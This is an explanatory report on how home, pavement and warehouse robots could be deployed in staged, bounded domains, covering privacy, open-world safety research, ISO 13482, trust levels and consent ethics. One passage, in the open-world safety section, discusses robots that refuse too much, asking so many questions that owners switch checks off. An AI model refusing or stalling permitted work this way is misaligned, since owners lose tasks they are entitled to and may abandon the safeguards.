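Owners of a remotely controlled robot have to accept that a stranger can see inside their home. They may also have to share recordings, since Tau uses the data from its cleanings to train future models. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it said that operators would need the owner's approval to connect, and that owners would be able to put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view.

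These measures help, but they rely on the company applying them every time. Visitors and children also never agreed to the arrangement. In 2022, journalists reported that pictures taken inside homes by test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners had leaked online.

Privacy can also conflict with safety. To explain an accident, engineers need a detailed record of what the robot saw and did, and a record made in a home also shows family life. One compromise would be to keep the recordings on the robot, delete them after a week, and send them to the maker only if something goes wrong and the owner agrees.

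### A proposal for staged placement

Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández (2025), in *Fostering Robots*, suggest placing robots with families for a limited time, as charities do with guide-dog puppies. The robot would go through three phases:

- **Play:** moving around one room with soft obstacles.
- **Family:** moving between rooms, through doorways and in changing light.
- **School:** small household projects, including some that need tools.

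The robot would have to pass a safety check before each promotion. Researchers would then test it in homes it had not trained in, and count interventions and incidents per 100 hours. Under the proposal's privacy rules, the robot would remove identifying details from recordings before they left it, visitors would see a notice and could opt out, and families could inspect and delete their records.

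Temporary placement has an advantage over selling robots because the organisation keeps control of the machine and can withdraw it. This is also part of Webb and colleagues' case for Waymo's gradual approach. But the proposal doesn't specify what a robot must achieve to pass each safety check, and those thresholds would determine how cautious the programme was.

Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández calculate that a trial comparing the phases with unstructured practice would need 64 homes in each group to detect a medium-sized difference in average score, or 167 in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50 to 65 percent. Trials of that size are feasible, but they are meant to compare training methods, not to rule out injuries. If 64 homes each used a robot for ten hours a week over ten weeks and nobody was seriously hurt, the rate could still be one serious injury per 2,100 hours, or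 about one a year for every four homes.

### Safety in unfamiliar situations

A domain sets the limits within which a robot should work, but a robot in a home may not notice when it has reached them. In October 2026, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot should keep people, animals and property safe even in situations that nobody prepared it for. The robot may fail at a chore as long as it fails harmlessly, which they call *safe non-completion*.

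The paper's main example is a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The robot can identify both objects, and its arm never comes near the pitcher, but moving the lamp pulls the pitcher to the floor. The robot followed its rule about collisions, which was the wrong rule for that scene.

Robots can also lose track of what they have finished. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, starts to rinse it and is called away. Later someone asks it to wipe a pale chair. If it recorded the cloth as clean when it began rinsing, it may spread paint over the chair. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot keep the cloth recorded as dirty until it has checked the cloth.

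A robot can also detect a danger too late to respond safely. In one experiment, a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds without accounting for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the arm's motion accounted for the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The extra 0.14 seconds is small, but a robot carrying tea past a child has to begin the gentler stop earlier, so it has to identify the cup as full in advance.

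Tsai and colleagues therefore want a robot to keep checking that its current rules still match the situation (*protection validity*) and that it still has a safe way to follow them (*protection viability*). They also want to separate safety rules from requests. If the owner has put a bedroom off limits, a guest's request for something from that room shouldn't cancel the rule.

For testing, they propose changing one hidden fact while keeping the task the same. For example, a robot could be asked to hand someone a glass that is cold, warm or dangerously hot. The glass may look identical on camera in all three cases, so a robot without a heat sensor would probably fail however good its model was. They would search for failures in simulation first, then repeat the important ones in a physical test home and hold a yearly competition there.

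The proposal identifies weaknesses in domains, but it is a research agenda with no new experiments. It also depends on someone specifying what to protect. A robot with a rule against spilling drinks on people might still pour one into a laptop, much as a car's written domain can omit smoke. And a robot that keeps every restriction until it has proof may ask so many questions that its owner switches the checks off. Tsai and colleagues want tests to count unnecessary refusals too, which would at least show how often robots are too cautious.

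They see a narrow domain as complementary to their approach, which seems right. The domain can keep the robot from starting dangerous chores, and the safety rules apply when an ordinary chore becomes dangerous.

### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and was confirmed by ISO in 2020, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers robots that do chores, robots that help people move and robots that carry people. Tsai and colleagues describe its subject as physical hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. The standard applies to intended use and to misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

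The standard works best when a robot has a fixed purpose. The maker of a robot that only folds clothes can list the foreseeable misuses, such as a child climbing on it, and design against them. If a robot accepts any spoken request, almost every household activity is a foreseeable use, from frying chips to bathing a baby. The maker then has to assess the hazards of all these activities or restrict which requests the robot accepts, in effect defining an operational design domain.

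The standard also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. Mchunu lists a top running speed of 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h, for NEO. A maker that wants to rely on the standard would have to limit the robot's speed, but a home robot doesn't need to move that fast anyway.

### Widening the domain in one household

In this example, two parents who live in a flat with a four-year-old and a cat rent a wheeled robot with two arms. The figures in this plan are illustrative, and anything the plan does not list is outside the robot's operational design domain.

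| Step | What the robot may do | Who may be near | Evidence from other homes | Check in this home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fold clothes in the spare room | Nobody, with the door shut | 3,000 loads across 300 homes without damage or injury | Five loads, with a parent watching by camera |
| 2 | The same | Adults and the cat | 3,000 entries, with the robot stopping in time | 20 entries, some in poor light |
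| 3 | Put away toys, clothes and plastic cups in the living room | Adults | 30,000 objects without a breakage | Parents remove medicines, candles and glass |
| 4 | Load the dishwasher, except knives, with the hob locked off | Adults | 3,000 loads, plus tests with hot, cold, full and empty cups | Test of the hob lock and a leak sensor |
| 5 | Put away soft toys and clothes, slowly | The child, with a parent in the room | Safe contact forces on child-sized dummies, then 300 home-years without an injury | A month of closer supervision |
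| 6 | Stir and move pans on the hob | One adult, with the child out of the kitchen | 3,000 forced interruptions in test kitchens, with the heat going off every time | Test of the cut-off on this hob |

The household can't produce this evidence by itself, because at two loads a week it would need 29 years to reach 3,000 loads. With 300 homes, the maker needs five weeks. The failure rates therefore have to come from other homes, and the check in this home only looks for ways it differs from them. Spreading the loads over 300 homes also helps because, if the robot works in all of them, the maker can be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 1 percent of similar homes.

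**Step 3** is a bigger change than it looks because the objects are no longer all soft. Even after 30,000 objects without a breakage, a robot that puts away 50 a day could still break one every 200 days. That rate is tolerable for plastic cups but not for a grandmother's vase.

**Step 5** needs the most evidence. To show that the robot injures a child in fewer than one home in 100 each year, the maker needs about 300 home-years without an injury. If Sunday's trial lasted six weeks, it amounted to just over two home-years. Even that result wouldn't be very reassuring, since there could still be up to 10,000 injuries a year across a million homes.

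The maker also can't collect those home-years without putting robots near children, so most of the protection at step 5 has to come from the hardware. The arms must be too weak and slow to injure a child, and the robot must have no gaps that could trap a finger. The maker can start with families whose children are older. A parent stays in the room throughout, and no later step leaves a child alone with the robot.

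Stopping is the wrong response to many problems at the hob, because a robot that freezes with oil on the heat can start a fire. The hob should switch off unless it receives a signal from the robot every few seconds, so that a crash, a flat battery or a lost connection also cuts the heat. Engineers can test this by interrupting the robot on purpose. Running 3,000 interruptions, one every five minutes, takes 250 hours.

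After completing steps 5 and 6, the robot still isn't allowed to cook while the child is in the kitchen. The child could pull on an arm holding a hot pan, and neither step tested that danger.

The family may also have to go back a step. If the robot breaks something because a new rug caught its wheels, only that home needs to go back until someone has dealt with the rug. If the cause is a software fault, every home with that version should go back. The home can also change without any change to the robot. A visiting friend may bring a two-year-old, or a baby may start to crawl, and the robot has to work around someone much closer to the floor than anyone in its earlier tests.

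## Are bounded domains the right template for robots?

The household plan restricts a robot's tasks, its strength and who it can be around much more than where it can go, so it already differs somewhat from the map and weather limits set for driverless cars. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, Yang and colleagues call driving "an engineering reference, rather than a direct template" for robots. They would keep bounded domains, scenario tests, fallbacks and staged deployment, but adapt them to machines that take open-ended instructions, touch things on purpose and can't always stop safely.

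The panel at the 2026 SAE World Congress was closer to the car industry's practice. Li and colleagues report that it recommended defining operating boundaries early, because they determine what data a company should collect, what it should test and how it should train users. The panel expected narrow uses to come first and the experience from them to support wider ones. Its advice rests on the judgement of five practitioners, two of them from General Motors and the car supplier Aptiv, rather than on a comparison of methods.

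### The argument in five premises

The case for starting with a narrow domain and gradually widening it depends on five premises:

1. Hazards vary with conditions that engineers can describe.
2. The company can keep the robot within those conditions.
3. Evidence from inside the domain supports the next expansion.
4. A narrow domain is useful enough to pay for itself.
5. A robot that leaves its domain can reach a safe state.

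A narrow domain doesn't reduce risk if engineers can't describe the hazards or the company can't enforce the limits. If evidence from the narrow domain doesn't apply to a wider one, the company can never justify expanding. If the narrow version isn't profitable, the company may fail before it can expand. Some robots will leave their domain, and people will get hurt unless those robots can stop safely.

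| Premise | Warehouses | Public places | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describable hazards | Mostly true, since the owner chooses the stock | True of crossings and crowds, less so of pranks | Doubtful, since every home has its own objects |
| Enforceable limits | True behind a fence | True of place, hours and speed | Partly true, and dependent on the family |
| Evidence supports expansion | True for similar parts | Weak from a campus to a high street | True only with many homes |
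| Narrow domain pays | True for some repetitive jobs | Uncertain | Doubtful for an expensive robot |
| Safe exit | True for most fixed arms, harder for humanoids | Usually true on a pavement, often false on a crossing | Depends on the task |

### Hazards that differ from home to home

*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a robotics blog post written after 1X opened orders for NEO, quotes Khurram Javed's objection that every household has some dishes that people must wash by hand, and that these change over time. No maker could list them all, so a domain that permits "dishes" is too wide, and one that permits only known models of plate is too narrow to be useful.

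The post replies that a robot can learn about each home separately. It would explore the home first, and the owner or a remote operator would then demonstrate anything it found difficult. That should work well for showing a robot where the plates go, but it won't reveal that a new glass is fragile.

A family could also give the robot a visible sign of a property it can't see. If they put only dishwasher-safe dishes to the left of the sink, the robot can follow the rule "load what is on the left". The rule fails if a guest puts a crystal glass on the left. A station operator doesn't have this option, because it can't ask passengers to sort their belongings.

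### Keeping a general-purpose robot within its limits

A home robot has no fence to protect people from its mistakes, and its model may let it attempt almost any request, so a list of permitted tasks might seem to have little effect.

Yang and colleagues answer this with a step they call *runtime admission*, in which separate software decides whether the robot may carry out an action the model proposes. The software checks the task, the robot's condition, the surroundings, the authority of whoever asked, the available fallbacks and whether existing evidence covers the request. It can then allow the action, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For example, it might let a robot continue a job at lower speed after someone enters the room.

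Such software can easily refuse "cook dinner", but "move that pan" would be harder to judge, because the pan could be cold and harmless or full of hot oil. To tell the difference, the software may have to rely on the same sensors as the model. The boundary is therefore strongest where the robot has an independent check, such as a signal from a locked hob. The station robot's limits on place and hours were likewise firmer than its limit on crowding.

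### How much a narrow record teaches

A robot that has reliably moved 50 kinds of boxed parts will probably manage a similar box, but it may have learned very little about anything else. TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025) reports 1X's view that a factory yields only 20 to 30 hours of useful training data before a robot stops learning from it.

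At that rate, a picking robot would learn all it could within four eight-hour shifts, a small part of the 500 hours it might need to prove a low drop rate. Most of its time in the narrow domain would help prove its reliability but not prepare it for the next job. The figure serves the interests of a company that sells home robots, and a factory that often changes its products would presumably offer more variety.

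But a company can train its model on data from many sites and still measure reliability in one. It can also test the robot in a new domain under supervision before relying on it there, as Waymo does in each new city. The record from the old domain then shows that the hardware, monitoring and staff work well, and the supervised trial supplies evidence about the new conditions. A grocery company moving robots from campuses to high streets needs such a trial as much as a company putting robots in homes does.

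### Whether a narrow domain can pay

At $499 a month, a robot that did nothing but fold two loads of laundry a week would cost about $57 a load. Weave's $8,000 laundry robot would cost about $15 a load over five years, before repairs. Few families would pay either price for folding alone, so makers of expensive home robots have a strong incentive to add chores before they have much evidence.

This problem is smaller in warehouses, where a robot can repeat one useful movement all day. Pavement robots also repeat a single job, but customers may not want enough deliveries, as Serve's reduced forecast suggests. At home, the best narrow product may be a cheap specialised machine, such as a robot vacuum. The SAE panel likewise thought conventional automation would sometimes be the better choice.

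A company can also keep operating in a narrow domain without making a profit if somebody funds it. Waymo's first driverless service gave at most 200 rides a week, which Waymo could afford as an Alphabet subsidiary. A start-up that depends on sales to households may have less time to become profitable.

### Choosing tasks that a robot can abandon

A company can choose a robot's tasks partly by how safely the robot can abandon them. A robot can stop folding a shirt at any point, but it can't safely stop halfway through helping someone out of a chair.

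Kröger and Brettin judge a road by whether a car could stop there at an acceptable risk, and the same test works for robot tasks. A pavement robot can master pavements before it attempts crossings. A home robot should take on tasks involving heat, heavy loads or physical care late, even if it performs them well in the laboratory.

Yang and colleagues would also let a robot keep working with reduced abilities, for example without a skill that depends on a broken sensor. They insist that this reduced mode needs its own explicit limits. Otherwise a company could treat a robot that has lost part of its vision as a slightly slower version of a fully working one.

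### The case for broad early release

Some developers think home robots need wide exposure from the start. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, argues in Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* that a robot becomes intelligent by seeing many different situations. To learn to pick up a coffee cup, it should see as many cups in as many settings as possible. The company aimed to put its NEO robot in thousands of homes in 2025 and to multiply that number by ten each year. Børnich said on NVIDIA's podcast that robots must "live and learn among us" to pick up habits such as being careful around a pet.

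TBPN Digest describes a plan to start with home robots that succeed at perhaps half their tasks, then improve them with feedback from the homes. According to the blog post on humanoids, Physical Intelligence took a year to collect about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first general model. A thousand home robots working two hours a day would record 730,000 hours in the same time.

The π0.5 experiments support the claim about variety, since performance generally improved with more training locations. But a robot can collect varied data without working autonomously everywhere it goes, just as Waymo's cars collected data with operators on board. 1X could place robots in many homes, have remote operators control them for unfamiliar chores, and let the model work alone only on chores where it has a good record.

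NEO's launch partly fits this description. The robot did nothing autonomously in a demonstration for the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Børnich still expected it to do most household tasks by itself when it shipped in 2026, though with varying quality at first. The safety of that plan depends on how 1X decides when the model can take over a chore from the operator, because a 50 percent success rate that is only annoying for folding towels could be dangerous for carrying soup.

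The amount of data may also matter less than Børnich suggests. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández cite LIMI, an experiment in which a language model trained on 78 carefully chosen examples of coding and research work outperformed models trained on far more data. But they call its extension to robots a conjecture. LIMI involved no robot, and its model was already capable before it was trained on those examples.

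The blog post favours releasing robots at scale but warns against assuming that a robot seen folding T-shirts can fold a sweatshirt. That is a good reason to approve chores one by one, even for a company that collects data everywhere.

### Limits on force, tasks, autonomy and claims

Companies can also limit a robot in ways that don't depend much on where it is.

| Limit | What it adds to limits on surroundings | What it misses |
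|---|---|---|
| Force, mass and speed | Makes contact less harmful, even in a situation nobody foresaw | Heat, blades, spills and blocked exits |
| Tasks | Keeps the robot from starting a dangerous job in a permitted room | Ordinary jobs that become dangerous |
| Autonomy | Lets a person catch mistakes that no rule covers | Fast accidents, and hazards the person can't see |
| Strength of the claim | Matches the robot's authority to the evidence | Any failure in the meantime, since it restrains nothing physically |

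A robot's written domain can include the first three, as Yang and colleagues recommend, but they work differently from a weather limit or a list of permitted rooms. A motor too weak to break a finger stays that weak whether or not the robot detects a child in the room.

**Force, mass and speed.** NEO relies heavily on physical limits. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes it as soft-bodied, slow-moving and still in need of human help. A 30 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has 15 joules of kinetic energy, but it would release about 265 joules if it fell over. A speed limit therefore does little about falls, its largest mechanical hazard, so the maker also has to keep the robot light or keep toddlers out of range.

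**Constant supervision** is the most flexible limit, because a person can recognise problems that engineers didn't anticipate. But a person reacts too slowly to prevent many collisions and falls. Yang and colleagues add that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it.

Supervision is also expensive. If each robot needs its own operator, the company saves no labour. Suppose one operator watches ten robots and each independently needs attention 2 percent of the time. Two or more will need attention at once for about eight minutes of an eight-hour shift, which is acceptable only if a robot can wait safely.

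*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels for how much a company has shown about a particular robot doing particular tasks under particular conditions.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Predefined behaviour under strict physical limits and continuous supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help |
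| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, including recovery from specified problems |
| T4 | Several tasks in a validated domain, including foreseeable failures, without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that the company keeps justified as the robot, its tasks and its surroundings change |

Unlike SAE's levels for cars, which describe how much the car does by itself, the T levels describe how well the evidence supports relying on the robot. A very general robot may be at T1 or T2 because its safeguards are poor, while a simple industrial machine may reach T4. The case for relying on a robot covers capability, remaining risk, engineering safeguards, evidence and management, and the robot's level can't be higher than the weakest safety-critical part of that case.

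One robot can therefore have different levels for laundry and cooking, and can lose a level after an unresolved incident or a change of hardware. If the same scale were applied to cars, Waymo could have claimed a higher level for city driving than for freeway driving after the June recall. But the scale has no numerical thresholds and isn't a certification scheme. Two assessors could put the same robot at different levels until an industry standard defines what each level requires.

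These limits are most useful in combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose a home robot receives 1,000 dangerous requests. Its task list excludes 95 percent of them, a remote operator stops 80 percent of the rest, and the robot's arms are too weak to cause harm in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Only one request would then lead to an injury.

That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a child is hidden from the camera in 20 of the 50 requests that get past the list, the operator can't see the child either, and the expected number of injuries rises from 1 to 2.6. Physical limits deserve priority because they don't depend on the camera. The company can then supervise the robot and restrict its tasks and surroundings to control the hazards that remain even with weak arms.

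### People who never agreed to take part

Even careful expansion exposes people to machines whose risks nobody fully knows. Reed, in *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, describes autonomous cars on freeways as a social experiment that few people have consented to join. The same objection applies to robots on pavements, and to home robots when there are visitors.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to assess its benefits and risks. By that standard, Waymo's service on Phoenix streets is becoming less experimental, but operating in Detroit snow would be a new experiment.

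He also sees gradual introduction as a response to the *control dilemma*, which the philosopher David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology early on, when they don't know its effects, but by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Introducing it in small steps lets people learn its effects while they can still change it.

Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions, adapted from the ethics of medical research, instead of requiring every affected person to consent. A company often can't identify everyone affected, and requiring their consent would give each person a veto, however great the benefit to everyone else. The information needed for an informed decision may also not exist yet. The table paraphrases the conditions and assesses how far gradual expansion meets each one.

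| Condition | Does gradual expansion meet it? |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Partly: simulation and closed tests should come first |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly: privacy is hard to protect in homes |
| Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Partly: a company may be able to stop but reluctant to |
| Containment of risks | Yes, if the limits work |
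| Deliberate scaling to limit harm and aid learning | Yes, if evidence sets the pace |
| Flexibility, without locking society in | Partly: robots are harder to withdraw once sold |
| No damage to society's resilience | Not by itself: a whole fleet can stall at once |
| Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Depends on the product |
| Clear responsibilities | Not by itself: agencies can leave gaps between them |
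| Informed subjects | Owners and riders usually, bystanders rarely |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Depends on the law |
| Influence over the experiment | Not by itself |
| Ability to withdraw | Customers can, pedestrians mostly can't |
| Protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people | Only if the plan includes it |
| Fair sharing of hazards and benefits | Not by itself: the first places bear more of the unknown risk |
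| Reversal of harm, or compensation | Partly: small steps limit the harm but don't pay for it |

Gradual expansion does best at containing harm and learning from experience. It does much less to give people a say or share the burdens fairly. Van de Poel presents the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a company that fails to meet one isn't automatically in the wrong, but it does owe the public a reason. Saving many lives might justify some loss of choice on the roads, but saving a family the work of folding laundry is a much weaker reason to put a visitor at risk.

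Driverless cars are partly comparable to learner drivers. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learners, and society licenses them and accepts some risk while they improve. But a fault in driverless software can appear in 4,000 cars overnight, and a company profits from the experiment in a way that a learner doesn't.

In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (2024), Mollen observes that scientists often need an ethics board's approval to study people, while private companies can test technology around them without it. He finds no difference between the two activities that justifies this, and warns that joint projects could avoid scrutiny by using the less regulated partner. Driving permits provide some oversight, but California's reviews focus on safety and passenger service, not on whether bystanders have a say.

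Extending the ordinary rules wouldn't solve everything. Mollen argues in *Prototype Ethics* (2025) that companies can't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in real-world tests without severely changing the tests. A street trial would make little progress if it had to stop for every pedestrian who didn't want to take part.

Consent seems easier in a home because the owner chooses the robot, but visitors and children are exposed to it too. Børnich told the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts a "social contract" in which 1X needs their data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Opting out of data use doesn't protect a visitor from a falling robot, though, and a child can't easily leave the home to avoid it.

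*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to employment. In a warehouse, the employer may agree to a robot trial on behalf of staff who have little choice about working beside the robot. If workers could refuse to share an aisle with it and still be paid, they would be closer to having a real right to withdraw.

Companies can also share data with the people who bear the risk. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) proposes sharing some driverless-car data with the public through a trusted body, to compensate affected communities and give them a means of control. A pavement-robot company could give councils its records of blocked ramps and bad crossings, and let them use the records to decide whether it may add more robots. A home-robot maker would have to publish counts of injuries, breakages and interventions instead of recordings, which would expose families' private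 lives.
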